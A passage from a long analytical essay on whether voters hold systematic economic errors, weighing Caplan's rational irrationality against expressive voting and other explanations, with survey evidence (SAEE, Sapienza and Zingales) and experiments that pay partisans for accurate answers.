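Friedman also pointed out that economists were much less favourable to markets from the 1930s to the 1970s, so their present agreement with Caplan may be temporary. Caplan replied that almost everyone was less favourable to markets then, and that economists were probably still more favourable than the public, though he admits that good data are lacking. If he is right, the direction of the gap has been stable. Its size still depends on when the survey is done, because the public's measured bias changes whenever economists change their minds, even if the public's own views stay the same.

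The minimum wage is a well-known case. For decades most economists taught that raising it puts low-paid workers out of work. In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania, and found no loss of jobs. Economists have argued ever since, and many now believe that moderate increases destroy few jobs. In *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?*, Hanson complains that reporters look for a contrary quote when economists say, "as they have for centuries", that a minimum wage raises unemployment, but some economists already disputed that claim when he wrote the post.

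Economists have also revised their views on imports from China. Many had expected workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition to find new ones fairly quickly. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed that the American regions most exposed to Chinese competition had lost manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment, and later work found that the damage lasted many years. These findings make it harder to dismiss worries about trade and jobs as a simple misunderstanding. They do not prove that the public was right in 1996, because most of the growth in Chinese imports came afterwards, and a country can gain from trade while some of its regions lose.

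### Tetlock's test of expert forecasts

Over almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked hundreds of experts to predict political and economic events, then compared their predictions with what happened. The experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. For example, they might rate the chances that economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or higher. On average they barely did better than random guessing, which Tetlock likened to the choices of a chimpanzee. Simple rules based on the assumption that the recent past would continue were more accurate than the experts, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Experts who drew on many small ideas did better than those who applied one big idea to everything.

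Caplan admired Tetlock's study but thought it underrated experts. In *Tackling Tetlock* he objects that Tetlock left out questions the experts would have considered dumb, which are the ones they agree on. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* he adds that the fixed answers made random guessing look too accurate. Someone who guesses next year's growth rate at random might say 40 percent, but with three sensible ranges to choose from, a random guess is right a third of the time. In Tetlock's one major comparison with laypeople, psychology undergraduates did worse than both the experts and chance. Caplan concludes that people should defer to experts on easy questions where they agree, and discount their predictions where they do not.

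His complaint about the choice of questions is fair. But Tetlock did not score the questions he left out, so his study cannot show that experts do well on them. Expert agreement does not prove that a question is easy either, because experts can share an error. The undergraduates' results suggest only that experts beat educated novices, not that experts are usually right.

Forecasting is also a different skill from understanding a policy's effects, which is what Caplan needs economists to do. An economist who can't predict whether growth will exceed 3 percent next year may still be right that a tariff would reduce it. Tetlock's results are a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but they provide little evidence about whether economists understand tariffs.

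### Questions that mix facts with values

The economist David Colander objected that economists have no special authority over what a society should want. Caplan replied that most policy opinions also depend on beliefs about how the world works, and cited a 1996 Gallup poll that split its sample in two. In one group, 81 percent favoured raising the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15 an hour. In the other, which was asked about an increase that would leave fewer jobs for low-paid workers, only 40 percent were in favour.

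So about half of the support seems to have depended on a belief about jobs, which economists might be able to correct. The other half came from people who would accept some job losses, perhaps because they cared more about higher pay for those who kept their jobs, and learning economics would not necessarily change their minds.

Wittman suspected that economic arguments against immigration often hide a dislike of outsiders. Caplan tested this with data from the General Social Survey. People's left-right ideology, used alone, predicted whether they wanted less immigration, but when he added their beliefs about how immigration affects economic growth, those beliefs predicted it far more strongly. Moving from the most favourable belief to the least shifted the predicted answer by about 1.3 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.3 for moving from one end of the ideological scale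 to the other. Caplan writes that ideology was no longer statistically significant, although the t-statistic of 3.16 in his footnote would normally count as significant.

The test does not rule out Wittman's explanation. Left-right ideology is a poor measure of dislike for foreigners, and disliking immigrants may lead people to believe that immigration harms growth. A strong link between a belief and a policy preference does not show which came first.

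Other questions are ambiguous. "Is trade good for the economy?" could refer to total output, the income of a typical family or jobs in the respondent's town. Steelman notes that 58 percent of Americans in a 2016 Gallup poll saw trade more as an opportunity for growth than as a threat. Yet Americans who supported higher taxes on Chinese imports outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Some of these people may have been confused, while others may have thought trade was good overall but wanted exceptions.

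Comparing the public's answers with economists' can mislead even when both groups use the same scale. The public gave excessive regulation a higher score than economists did, but ranked it sixteenth among the SAEE's 18 problems, while economists ranked it fifth. The public therefore seems more worried than economists about regulation if we compare scores, but less worried if we compare ranks. Caplan agrees that this question is hard to interpret.

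### Nineteen statements put to both groups

*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) is the most direct study of why economists and the public disagree. It used answers from the University of Chicago panel, whose 41 economists included both Democrats and Republicans. Between December 2011 and December 2012, Sapienza and Zingales put simplified versions of 19 of the panel's statements to representative samples of about 1,000 American households. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the economists and the public by 35 percentage points on average.

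| Statement, in short | Public agreeing | Economists agreeing | Economists uncertain or without an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School vouchers would benefit most students | 56% | 51% | 43% |
| The benefits of the 2009 stimulus will exceed its costs | 43% | 53% | 33% |
| Gasoline prices change mainly because of market factors | 54% | 92% | 8% |
| Stock prices are hard to predict | 55% | 100% | 0% |
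| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 46% | 92% | 3% |
| NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, left Americans better off on average | 46% | 95% | 5% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 76% | 11% | 31% |
| A carbon tax reduces emissions more cheaply than standards for cars | 23% | 93% | 5% |

An average gap of 35 points does not mean that the two groups usually took opposite sides. Majorities of both groups agreed with seven of the 19 statements, including the one about stock prices, where the gap was still 45 points. The gap tended to be larger where economists were more certain. This may reflect their expertise, but it is partly arithmetic. Between 23 and 76 percent of the public agreed with each statement, so when economists were nearly unanimous, they were bound to be far from the public.

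Wording mattered too. In the SAEE, only 22 percent of the public blamed supply and demand for higher gasoline prices when the alternative was oil companies seeking profits. In the later survey, 54 percent agreed that market factors were mainly responsible for price changes. Opinion may have changed in the sixteen years between the surveys, but many people could also believe both explanations. Economists and the public also did not always receive the same statement. On school vouchers, where the gap between them was smallest, economists were asked about giving students the option of a voucher, while the public was asked about spending the existing education budget on vouchers, according to Sapienza and Zingales's online appendix.

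Politics explained little of the disagreement. The economists were further to the left than the public on economic policy and trusted both markets and the government more. When Sapienza and Zingales compared the economists only with Democrats who had at least moderate trust in markets, the average gap was still 30 points.

They then tested whether people would change their answers if they knew what economists thought. Interviewers read three of the statements to a new sample, but first said that nearly all economic experts agreed with each one. Agreement rose from 23 to 26 percent for the carbon tax and from 46 to 51 percent for NAFTA. For the statement that stock prices are hard to predict, it fell from 55 to 42 percent. Two samples of 1,000 people can easily differ by 4 points through chance, so chance may explain the carbon tax result, but the 13-point fall is too large for that.

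Sapienza and Zingales conclude that the public does not lack knowledge, or at least not knowledge that it could gain by hearing the experts' opinion. But people who hear that economists favour a carbon tax learn a conclusion without the reasons for it, whereas Caplan's enlightened public would have studied economics for years. The experiment is therefore more a test of whether people defer to economists than of whether they understand economics. Sapienza and Zingales also found that 70 percent of people expected car standards to make cars more expensive. But someone can know that both policies cost money without knowing which is cheaper for the same cut in emissions.

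They considered several other explanations. Economists may read statements more literally. Strictly speaking, the $800 billion stimulus lowered unemployment if it created a single extra job. Of the economists, 92 percent agreed that it had lowered unemployment, but only 53 percent thought it was worth the cost. The public's agreement with the two statements was nearly identical, at 46 and 43 percent, as if people were judging both times whether the stimulus was a good idea. The panel's answers are not anonymous, so its members may also have treated the statements as exam questions.

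Economists are also used to adding up gains and losses. Suppose a trade agreement gives 10 people $1,000 each and costs 90 people $50 each. The average person gains $55, but 90 of the 100 people are worse off. If everyone judges by personal experience, most will say the agreement did harm, and an economist will correctly say it did good on average. Some people seem to answer from personal experience. Of those who said that NAFTA had made the average citizen worse off, 20 percent explained that they were personally worse off. But the gap between economists and the public was not reliably larger for statements about averages, so this cannot explain the gap in general.

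Sapienza and Zingales attribute the disagreement between economists and the public mostly to distrust of assumptions that economists leave unstated. A carbon tax raises money, and an economist who calls it cheaper than standards for cars probably assumes that the government will return that money fairly. Interviewers asked people who preferred the standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to cut their other taxes to compensate. Only 17 percent said yes. When asked why not, 51 percent of the others said they did not trust the government to return the money, and 14 percent said they did not trust experts. People who trusted the government more were also more likely to agree that a carbon tax is cheaper, but trust made no detectable difference among economists.

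This is good evidence that the two groups were answering different questions. The economists judged how the carbon tax would work under an ideal government, while much of the public judged how it would work under the government they had, which may be the more useful question for a voter.

Distrust of government explains the other large gaps less well. It had no detectable effect on the public's answers about "Buy American" rules, where the groups were 64 points apart. But people who distrusted markets were more likely to agree that such rules help, which is closer to what Caplan would call anti-market bias.

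Among the economists too, those who trusted the government more were more likely to say that the stimulus and the bailouts of banks and car makers were worth their cost. Their trust made no detectable difference to whether they thought the stimulus had lowered unemployment. Only about thirty economists answered these questions, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. But the pattern suggests that a consensus about a policy's effects is a safer yardstick than a consensus about whether the policy was worthwhile. Sapienza and Zingales warn against using the panel's answers as a guide to policy.

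### Other ways to check the public's beliefs

Expert opinion is most useful when a question is factual but nobody can look up the answer. Other questions call for other yardsticks.

| Yardstick | Suitable questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official statistics | The unemployment rate, or foreign aid's share of the budget | They rarely show what caused what |
| Later outcomes | Predictions with a date and a clear result | Luck affects single cases, and nobody observes the policy not chosen |
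| Expert consensus | The effects of a policy that experts have studied | Experts may share errors or unstated assumptions |
| The person's own view when informed | Policies that people judge partly by their values | Someone has to choose the information |

Official statistics provide the clearest evidence of shared error. The public's average guess in the SAEE put unemployment nearly four times too high, and a difference in values cannot explain that. But ignorance of facts does not always lead to bad decisions. Estlund compares voters to parents, many of whom would fail a test on nutrition and child development, but he does not conclude that they are bad parents.

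Outcomes can show whether a prediction was right, but one correct prediction is weak evidence of who understands the economy better. The SAEE's economists were optimistic about living standards over the next five years, and the boom of the late 1990s matched their answer. A severe recession would have matched the public's answer without any change in either group's reasoning. Outcomes are less useful for judging claims about causes. Unemployment after the 2009 stimulus is on record, but we can only estimate what it would have been without the stimulus.

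Asking how people would judge a policy if they were better informed avoids treating economists' values as correct. Caplan accepts this standard, since he takes voters' basic values as given and questions only their factual beliefs. Deliberative polls apply it to real people. But the organisers must decide which facts to present, and on disputed matters such as minimum wages they will usually turn to experts. The standard therefore excludes the experts' values but not their factual errors.

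### Correlated error or bias

Suppose the economists are right about trade and the public is wrong. Hanson would call the public's mistakes a bias only if people could avoid them with little effort, which is narrower than the statistical meaning of the word. If the public is wrong because it has never studied economics, he would call the mistakes correlated errors. The distinction doesn't change an election result, but it affects the remedy. Good information should correct ignorance, but it may do little for people who don't want to be corrected.

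Hanson suspects that ignorance is not the main cause. His students readily accept what physicists say about the universe, however strange, but they arrive with firm opinions about the economy and resist the standard view. He thinks people may want to believe certain things about society, and that they may, for example, be suspicious of foreigners because it looks like loyalty. His evidence is his experience as a teacher, which could have other explanations. Students have direct experience of prices and employers but not of extra dimensions, and nobody asks them to support a policy because of a theory in physics.

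Sapienza and Zingales's experiment seems to fit Hanson's suspicion, because people heard the experts' opinion from the interviewers without having to look for it and hardly changed their answers. But a correction makes an error easy to avoid only if people have good reason to trust it. Someone who doubts that the government will return the money from a carbon tax, for example, doesn't learn whether it will by hearing that economists agree. A better way to tell whether people are indulging a belief is to give them something to lose by being wrong and see whether they still hold it.

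## Why a shared error could persist: rational irrationality and expressive voting

Rational ignorance explains why voters know little, but not why they are confident or why most of them would make the same mistake. Caplan argues that voters enjoy some false beliefs and lose almost nothing by holding them. Others think that voters may know the truth and still vote for what sounds good, or that shared errors can arise without any motive.

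### Why ignorance alone should leave people in doubt

Caplan argues that a commuter who underestimates the traffic every day can no longer blame a lack of information, because she learns on each trip that she was wrong. Voters who only lack information should err in both directions.

He thinks slanted information should not change this, because ignorant people are not necessarily gullible. Someone who knows nothing about cars can still disbelieve a used-car salesman. Suppose a government proposes ten programmes. Four would each make the typical voter $100 better off, and six would each take $100 from that voter and give it to an interest group. A voter who can't tell which are which expects to lose $20 on each, and so should oppose all ten. By this reasoning, ignorance should make voters suspicious of whatever politicians propose.

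The traffic example makes the argument look stronger than it is, though, because the commuter finds out every day whether she was right. Nobody sees how the economy would have done without a tariff. A sensible person with little evidence can be wrong for decades, and people who have all seen the same evidence may be wrong in the same way.

Jeffrey Friedman made a similar point in the Cato Unbound debate. At a conference, economists had wondered why Scandinavian countries kept giving foreign aid after the economist Peter Bauer had argued that it does harm. One suggestion was that giving aid made people feel good. Friedman asked whether anyone had translated Bauer into Finnish, Norwegian or Swedish, implying that people there might not know his argument.

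Caplan replied that merely ignorant people would be grateful for free information, not angry. He thinks many people treat economics like religion, dismissing alternatives without looking into them. Confidence and anger are therefore better evidence for his theory than error. But his reports of both come mainly from his own teaching, and people also get angry when they sincerely think someone is wrong about something important.

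### Beliefs that cost almost nothing

Caplan's theory of rational irrationality assumes that people value some beliefs for their own sake, because they find them comforting, flattering or exciting. Caplan bases this on introspection and on what people say about themselves. Whittaker Chambers, for example, wrote that he broke with Communism "slowly, reluctantly, in agony". The theory also assumes that people indulge such beliefs more when being wrong does them less harm, just as they buy more of other things when the price falls.

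Suppose a woman enjoys believing that foreign goods are junk. If she therefore pays $200 extra for a washing machine that is no better than an imported one, she bears the whole cost. As a voter she pays far less. Let D be the amount she would lose if a harmful policy won, and p the chance that her vote decides the election. The expected cost of voting for the policy is

p × D

With the figures used earlier for rational ignorance, $1,000 and one chance in ten million, the belief's expected cost to her is a hundredth of a cent. Even a cent's worth of pleasure from the belief is a hundred times that. But if most voters do the same, the policy wins, and each of them loses $1,000 in return for a cent's worth of pleasure, while voters who resisted the belief also lose $1,000.

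No single voter could have prevented this by thinking more carefully, so nobody has a selfish reason to do so. Caplan compares the problem to air pollution. One driver's exhaust may cost each person a tenth of a cent, but the exhaust of a million drivers costs each person $1,000.

The theory can explain how the same person can shop sensibly and vote foolishly. If her favourite illusions are worth at most ten cents to her, she will give them up when making almost any purchase, and will look rational to an economist who studies her shopping, but she can still keep them all when she votes.

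Friedman objected that nobody can believe what they know to be false, but Caplan's theory doesn't require anyone to do so. In the Cato Unbound exchange, Caplan describes someone who hastily accepts conclusions they want to be true and resists those they want to be false. In the book, he suggests that people, mostly unconsciously, watch for subjects on which a mistake would hurt them and think harder about those.

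The calculation counts only the voter's own loss, which fits poorly with Caplan's view that voters mostly want what is best for the country. He has good evidence for that view. Older Americans support Social Security no more than younger ones do, and men who might be drafted support the draft about as much as other people do. Smoking is one of the few exceptions. Looser restrictions were favored by 61.5 percent of heavy smokers, compared with 13.9 percent of people who had never smoked.

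If the policy costs 200 million people $1,000 each, a one-in-ten-million chance of causing it is an expected loss of $20,000 to the country. A voter who weighted other people's losses at a thousandth of her own would count that as $20, far more than a cent.

Caplan explains unselfish voting by its low expected cost. If the chance of deciding the election is one in 100,000, voting to raise one's own taxes by $1,000 has an expected cost of one cent. People with very little altruism can therefore vote generously, but they may not be altruistic enough to give up a belief they enjoy. This is consistent, but the theory then needs voters who care only slightly about others, or who never work out how much a careless vote could harm them.

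### Whether beliefs follow the stakes

One of Caplan's examples is Stalin's treatment of two sciences. Marxist philosophers objected to both genetics and modern physics. In biology, Stalin backed the quack Trofim Lysenko. Thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their jobs, and Soviet agriculture suffered. Ideologues tried to start a similar purge of physics. But Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific work on the atomic bomb, warned the project's political chief that rejecting relativity and quantum mechanics would mean giving up the bomb. The authorities, probably on Stalin's orders, abruptly cancelled a conference that would have begun the purge. Caplan thinks Stalin sincerely believed in Marxism but became more objective when an error threatened his power.

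The story fits the theory, but Stalin may also have found it easier to tell who was right about physics than about agriculture, because a bomb test gives a clear result and a bad harvest can have many causes. High stakes and clear results often go together, so it is hard to know which improved his judgment.

Caplan's everyday examples are weaker, and he concedes that examples cannot prove him right. His students get angry when he says that pushing up wages causes unemployment, yet none of them asks for a million dollars a year on a job application. He adds that protectionists mostly ignore where a product comes from when they shop. But a student can know that no employer would pay her a million dollars and still doubt that a modest minimum wage causes unemployment. And a shopper who thinks imports hurt the country can buy one without changing her mind, because a single purchase makes almost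 no difference.

### Whether voters know how little one vote counts

People can respond only to the consequences they expect. Friedman pointed out in the Cato Unbound debate that Caplan treats religious errors as doing little harm to the believer, but that someone who expects damnation for choosing the wrong doctrine thinks no error could be worse. He and the political scientist Stephen Bennett also objected that voters don't know how little a single vote counts. If so, they can't be neglecting the truth for that reason.

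Caplan concludes in his book that most people know, at least subconsciously, that one vote does not count. Turnout fell significantly when governments charged a tax for voting, even though people often say that every vote matters. He guesses that a tax of a couple of hundred dollars would cut turnout in a presidential election from 50 percent to 5 percent.

People's refusal to pay a poll tax is evidence that they don't think they are likely to decide the election, but they could still overestimate their influence enough to make error look expensive. Suppose a man thinks his vote has one chance in a hundred of saving him $1,000. He values it at $10, so he too would refuse to pay $200 to vote. But he would also think that a wrong vote costs him $10, which is 100,000 times the true figure in the earlier example, and he would keep a false belief only if he enjoyed it enough to accept that loss.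 Some people also stayed home because they could not afford the tax.

Voters might reason carelessly about politics without ever estimating the odds that their vote will decide the election. Someone who misjudges a used car soon gets repair bills, while someone who misjudges immigration policy usually notices no consequence, so people could learn to think carefully about cars but not about immigration. This explanation still predicts that people reason worse about politics, but it makes their errors look less like a choice and more like the uncorrected mistakes that Friedman describes.

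### Voting as self-expression

The economist Geoffrey Brennan (not the philosopher Jason Brennan) and the philosopher Loren Lomasky developed a related theory, expressive voting, in *Democracy and Decision*, to which Caplan says he owes a great deal. They compare voters to football fans, who cheer to show their loyalty rather than to win the game. Similarly, someone may vote to express patriotism or compassion, whatever the policy would achieve.

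They apply it to a referendum on going to war. Suppose, with invented figures, that a war would cost each voter $50,000 and that voting for it gives each of them a dollar's worth of pride. If a single vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result, the expected cost to a voter of voting for war is half a cent. Everyone could therefore vote for war without believing anything false about it, even though each of them would choose peace if deciding alone.

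The theory also explains why prejudice may be stronger in politics than in business. A shopkeeper who refuses to serve black customers loses their money, but he can vote for a bigoted candidate and lose almost nothing.

Caplan's voter thinks a tariff will make the country richer. An expressive voter may know it will make the country poorer and support it anyway to show loyalty. If either learned that their vote would decide the result, the expressive voter could switch sides at once, but Caplan's voter would first have to reconsider whether tariffs work.

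Caplan accepts that one person can be both kinds of voter, but he thinks false belief is usually the better explanation. Few protectionists think that tariffs do economic harm, and he doubts that supporting tariffs would still feel good to them if they believed it did harm.

The 1996 survey seems to support Caplan, because its questions were about how the economy works, not how people would vote. But he also says people have about as little incentive to think seriously about a survey as about an election, so they may use both to express themselves. Someone who calls jobs going overseas a major problem may just be showing sympathy for laid-off workers. Survey answers alone cannot show whether people believe what they say.

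### Why the errors would lean the same way

People have little reason to correct a mistake when their own error does them little harm, but this doesn't explain why they share the same mistake. Caplan accepts that opposite delusions could cancel out, just as random errors do. His theory therefore predicts bad policy only if most people find the same falsehoods appealing.

He believes they do. In his Cato Unbound essay, he writes that blaming foreigners for economic problems feels better than blaming ourselves. He also thinks one dislike can produce several errors. Someone who dislikes imports is likely to overestimate how many there are, how many jobs they destroy and how unfairly other countries trade.

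This is plausible, but much of the evidence for these tastes comes from the beliefs they are supposed to explain. Caplan acknowledges that irrationality allows a wide range of outcomes, and that researchers need data on public opinion to find out which errors people make. The 1996 survey can supply that data, but it can't also serve as an independent test of why the errors lean the way they do.

The public's pessimism is especially hard to explain as a belief held for pleasure, since it isn't obvious why anyone would enjoy believing that most new jobs pay badly. Caplan quotes the philosopher David Hume, who thought that blaming the present and admiring the past was "strongly rooted in human nature". But this tendency could be a quirk of memory, which might persist even when it harmed the person who had it.

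### Shared errors that nobody needs to enjoy

People who follow the same news can share an error even if every report is true. Suppose a factory closes and lays off 500 people in one day, and over the next month 500 firms each hire one person. The evening news reports only the closure, so viewers may conclude that jobs are disappearing. Wittman argued that voters can allow for obvious exaggeration, such as the defence department's claims about how much equipment it needs, but it is much harder to allow for events that nobody reported.

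People may also share an error because they use the same mental shortcuts. If they think of trade as sharing out a cake, they will assume that one country's gain is another's loss. Friedman argued that human minds evolved in hunter-gatherer groups and are poorly equipped to reason about modern economies. Caplan agreed that evolution may help explain which economic errors people make, but saw no conflict between this and his claim that people become more rational when their errors harm them more.

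The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo have studied another mechanism, in which voters judge policies by past results but overlook the fact that they see a policy's results only when that policy was chosen. Suppose that growth is 3 percent in good years and 1 percent in bad ones, whatever the government does, and that voters choose tax cuts only when they see signs of a good year. The record will show growth of 3 percent with tax cuts and 1 percent without them. Voters who judge tax cuts by this record will credit them with two points of growth that the cuts did not cause, and more years of the same record will not correct the mistake.

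A related oversight can waste what some voters know. *Ignorance and Naivete in Large Elections* (Martinelli, 2011) models a vote between two options, one of which is better for everybody. Each voter initially favours one option slightly, but can make an effort to get a clue about which is better. A fully rational voter who has not done so realises that her vote matters only if the result is nearly tied, and that she might then overturn the choice of better-informed people. She may therefore abstain. If everyone is rational and some people can get clues with very little effort, those few decide the election, and a large electorate almost always picks the better option.

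Some voters in the model are naive: they do not realise that other people's votes contain information, so they vote for their original favourite even when they have learned nothing more. If getting information takes effort for everyone, almost nobody in a large election gets any, and the votes contain hardly any information. Rational voters then have no reason to abstain, and they vote for their favourites too. The option that was more popular at the start usually wins, whether or not it is better. The better option can still win if some voters receive information without effort.

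Voters in Martinelli's model get no pleasure from holding false beliefs about the options. Adding naive voters can even help when there are already many, because a naive voter who receives a clue is more willing than a rational one to follow it against his original preference.

The explanations differ in what they predict would happen if conditions changed.

| Explanation | If being wrong became costly | If people received reliable information |
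|---|---|---|
| Rational ignorance | They would look for information or admit doubt | They would accept it |
| Rational irrationality | They would think harder, even without new information | They would resist it if they liked the old belief |
| Expressive voting | They would act on what they already knew | Their votes might not change |
| The same slanted news | They would look for other sources | They would improve if they trusted it |
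| Mental shortcuts | They would improve only if they could find a better method | They would improve if it explained their mistake |
| Selective evidence | They might not realise that anything was missing | They would improve if it covered the missing cases |

Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart. If people answer more accurately when someone pays them to be right, they may have thought harder, as Caplan's theory predicts. Or they may have already known the right answer and stopped using the question to express an attitude.

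## Experiments that change the cost of being wrong

Suppose unemployment fell under a Democratic president, and a Republican tells a pollster that it rose. She may know that it fell and say otherwise to support her party. Or she may believe a hunch she has had no reason to check, and would drop it if she stood to lose something by being wrong. Caplan's theory of rational irrationality predicts this second kind of error. She may also sincerely believe that unemployment rose and be willing to bet on it. An ordinary survey records the same answer in all three cases, so experimenters vary how much a respondent loses by answering wrongly.

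### Votes that hardly matter

In 1971 the economist Gordon Tullock imagined a man who would never give $100 to charity but might vote for a tax that took $100 from everyone in his group and donated it. He might do so because his vote was unlikely to decide the result. The theory of expressive voting therefore predicts that people will vote for charity more often when their votes are less likely to be decisive.

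Carter and Guerette ran the first test in *An Experimental Study of Expressive Voting* (1992). Each participant chose between cash and a donation to charity, with a high or low probability that the choice would count. The results weakly supported the theory, but the support disappeared when Carter and Guerette changed the experiment's settings.

Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, review the tests that followed. In 1996 Alastair Fischer told a class of 82 students that one of them would receive 200 Australian dollars, and had them choose under eight different rules whether the money would be kept or go to charity. Under some rules a student's own choice could decide the outcome, and under another only the other students' votes counted. Sixty-two students made the same choice under all eight rules, and Fischer found that the rules had a significant effect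 only among the other 20.

In 2004 Jean-Robert Tyran gave 220 people in classrooms about $10 each, let them vote on donating it, and asked how they expected others to vote. Someone who expects a landslide either way can vote for charity knowing that their vote is unlikely to change the result. Expressive voting therefore predicts more yes votes from these people. Instead, people voted yes more often the more yes votes they expected, as if they wanted to be on the winning side.

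Other experiments let a randomly chosen voter decide for the group, so participants knew their exact chance of being decisive. In a study of 104 participants, Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni found that people voted for the fairer option more often as that chance fell. Moses Shayo and Alon Harel had 360 people vote in groups of six on how to divide $50. Among those with money at stake, 29 percent chose an equal split when their chance of deciding was 24 percent, and 40 percent did so when it was 0.01 percent, a marginally significant difference. Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad found no effect in a study of 459 participants.

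Of the nine studies that Tyran and Wagner count, two clearly support the theory of expressive voting, three support it weakly and four do not support it. Even in Shayo and Harel's experiment, cutting a voter's chance of being decisive by a factor of more than 2,000 changed only 11% of votes. Nobody in these experiments had to believe anything false, so they test expressive voting but provide little evidence about mistaken beliefs that have little consequence for the people who hold them.

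In *Partisan bias and expressive voting*, Robbett and Matthews (2018) came closer to Caplan's question by asking partisans about facts. Some people answered for themselves, while others voted on an answer as part of a group. The voters gave more partisan answers. Free information narrowed the gap between the parties, but voters generally didn't buy information when it had a price, as rational ignorance predicts. In March 2020 they ran a similar comparison using questions about the pandemic. People answering alone were again much less partisan than voters, and were far more likely to answer correctly when the truth challenged their party's preferred view.

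The researchers attributed most of the difference to what people chose to say, since people in both conditions should have had the same beliefs. But people may also think harder when their answer will decide the matter, so the result is consistent with carelessness when little depends on the answer as well as with insincerity.

### Paying people to be right

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, began with a model of who should respond to payment. A Democrat chooses between two answers, one of which flatters her party. Let p be the probability she gives to the flattering answer being true, c the pleasure she gets from giving it, and I the payment for being right. If the value she puts on giving a true answer is 1, she chooses the flattering answer when

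c > (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

If she thinks the flattering answer has a 30 percent chance of being true, she gives it only if c is above 0.4 when unpaid, or above 0.8 when I is 1. Payment can therefore change the answers of people who suspect the truth and don't enjoy cheering for their side too much. If p is one half, the right-hand side is zero whatever the payment, so someone with no idea which answer is true loses nothing by choosing the flattering one.

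The first experiment, in October 2008, included 419 Democrats and Republicans. For some of them, each correct answer earned an entry, worth perhaps 17 cents, in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. Everyone had 20 seconds per question, which left little time to look anything up. The second experiment, in 2012, included 795 partisans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Some were paid between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. Another group was also paid for answering "don't know", at a fifth to a third of the rate for a correct answer.

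In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked nationally representative samples of 618 Americans in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008 about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They paid some respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In 2008 they gave others no money but told them that accuracy was really important.

The two teams measured bias differently. Bullock and colleagues used the gap between the average answers of each party's supporters, as a percentage of the answer scale. Prior and colleagues subtracted the percentage of answers that erred against the respondent's party from the percentage that erred in its favour.

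| Experiment | Incentive | Bias without it | Bias with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | Entries in a prize draw | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | Payment for correct answers | 14.5 | 5.8 | 60% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | Payment for correct answers and "don't know" | 14.5 | 2.8 | 81% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 and 2008 | Payment for correct answers | 11.5 | 6.1 | 47% |
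| Prior and colleagues, 2008 only | Request for accuracy | 9.9 | 3.4 | 66% |

When people were paid for answering "don't know", they gave that answer 48 percent of the time. The smallest payment offered was worth about as much as a blind guess, so people who took it must have had little confidence in any answer. Bullock and colleagues scored every "don't know" as neutral, so the partisan gap was bound to shrink if those people would otherwise have favoured their own party. About half of the gap that remained when only correct answers were paid disappeared this way. The miracle of aggregation assumes that people who know nothing err at random, but many of these people apparently knew they lacked the answer and still leaned towards their party.

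Asking people to answer accurately worked about as well as paying them $2 per answer, though it didn't change what they stood to lose by being wrong. A theory in which people respond only to those stakes can't easily explain this. Prior and colleagues suggest that many partisans treat factual questions as questions of opinion unless something prompts them not to. The incentives made no difference to people who knew little about politics, probably because they had no better answer to give.

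Payment also improved accuracy much less than it reduced partisan bias. In Prior and colleagues' surveys, it raised the share of correct answers from about 32 to 37 percent. These levels depend on how close an answer had to be to count as correct, but most of the mistakes evidently remained.

Later experiments have usually found smaller effects than these. Across 44 American studies that used payments, requests and other techniques, the average gap between the parties shrank by about a quarter, from 19 to 14 percent of the scale. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap by about a third.

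### Lies, careless beliefs and firm beliefs

Bullock and colleagues interpret the unpaid answers mainly as partisan cheering, and think their results should ease worries that Democrats and Republicans perceive different realities. In a post on Econlib (2013), Caplan replied that the results fit rational irrationality equally well. Partisans may sincerely believe their unpaid answers but think more carefully when a wrong answer costs them money. He finds this more plausible than the idea that so many self-righteous people are knowingly deceiving a pollster. Under either interpretation, he thinks the results offer no reassurance about democracy, because nobody pays voters to be right, so elections resemble the unpaid survey.

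His second point seems stronger than his first. In the 2008 experiment, unpaid respondents whose answers were one standard deviation more favourable to the Democrats were 22 points more likely to intend to vote for Barack Obama. Among respondents paid for accuracy, the difference was 13 points. Unpaid answers were thus more closely related to intended votes, although party loyalty could have produced both. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, likewise question whether insincere answers are good news for democracy. Someone who misreports a fact out of loyalty may also act on that loyalty in politics, whatever she privately believes.

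Some answers are almost certainly insincere. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of his crowd and Obama's and asked which was larger. About 15 percent of Republicans chose the obviously smaller crowd, compared with 4 percent of Democrats. The answer was visible in the photographs, so careless thinking is a poor explanation for the difference. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let people choose which information to consult before answering, and found no evidence that payment changed their choices. If payment had made people think more carefully, as Caplan supposes, they might have searched more even-handedly.

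Other disagreements look sincere. PsyPost describes an experiment in which the political scientist Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict official figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation that were not yet public. He offered some participants $2 for a correct prediction, and his results suggest that insincerity does not explain the partisan gap in economic views after Trump's victory in 2024. Beliefs that persist despite a reward for accuracy are also evidence against the idea that people hold false beliefs because they lose little by being wrong, at least when the reward is $2.

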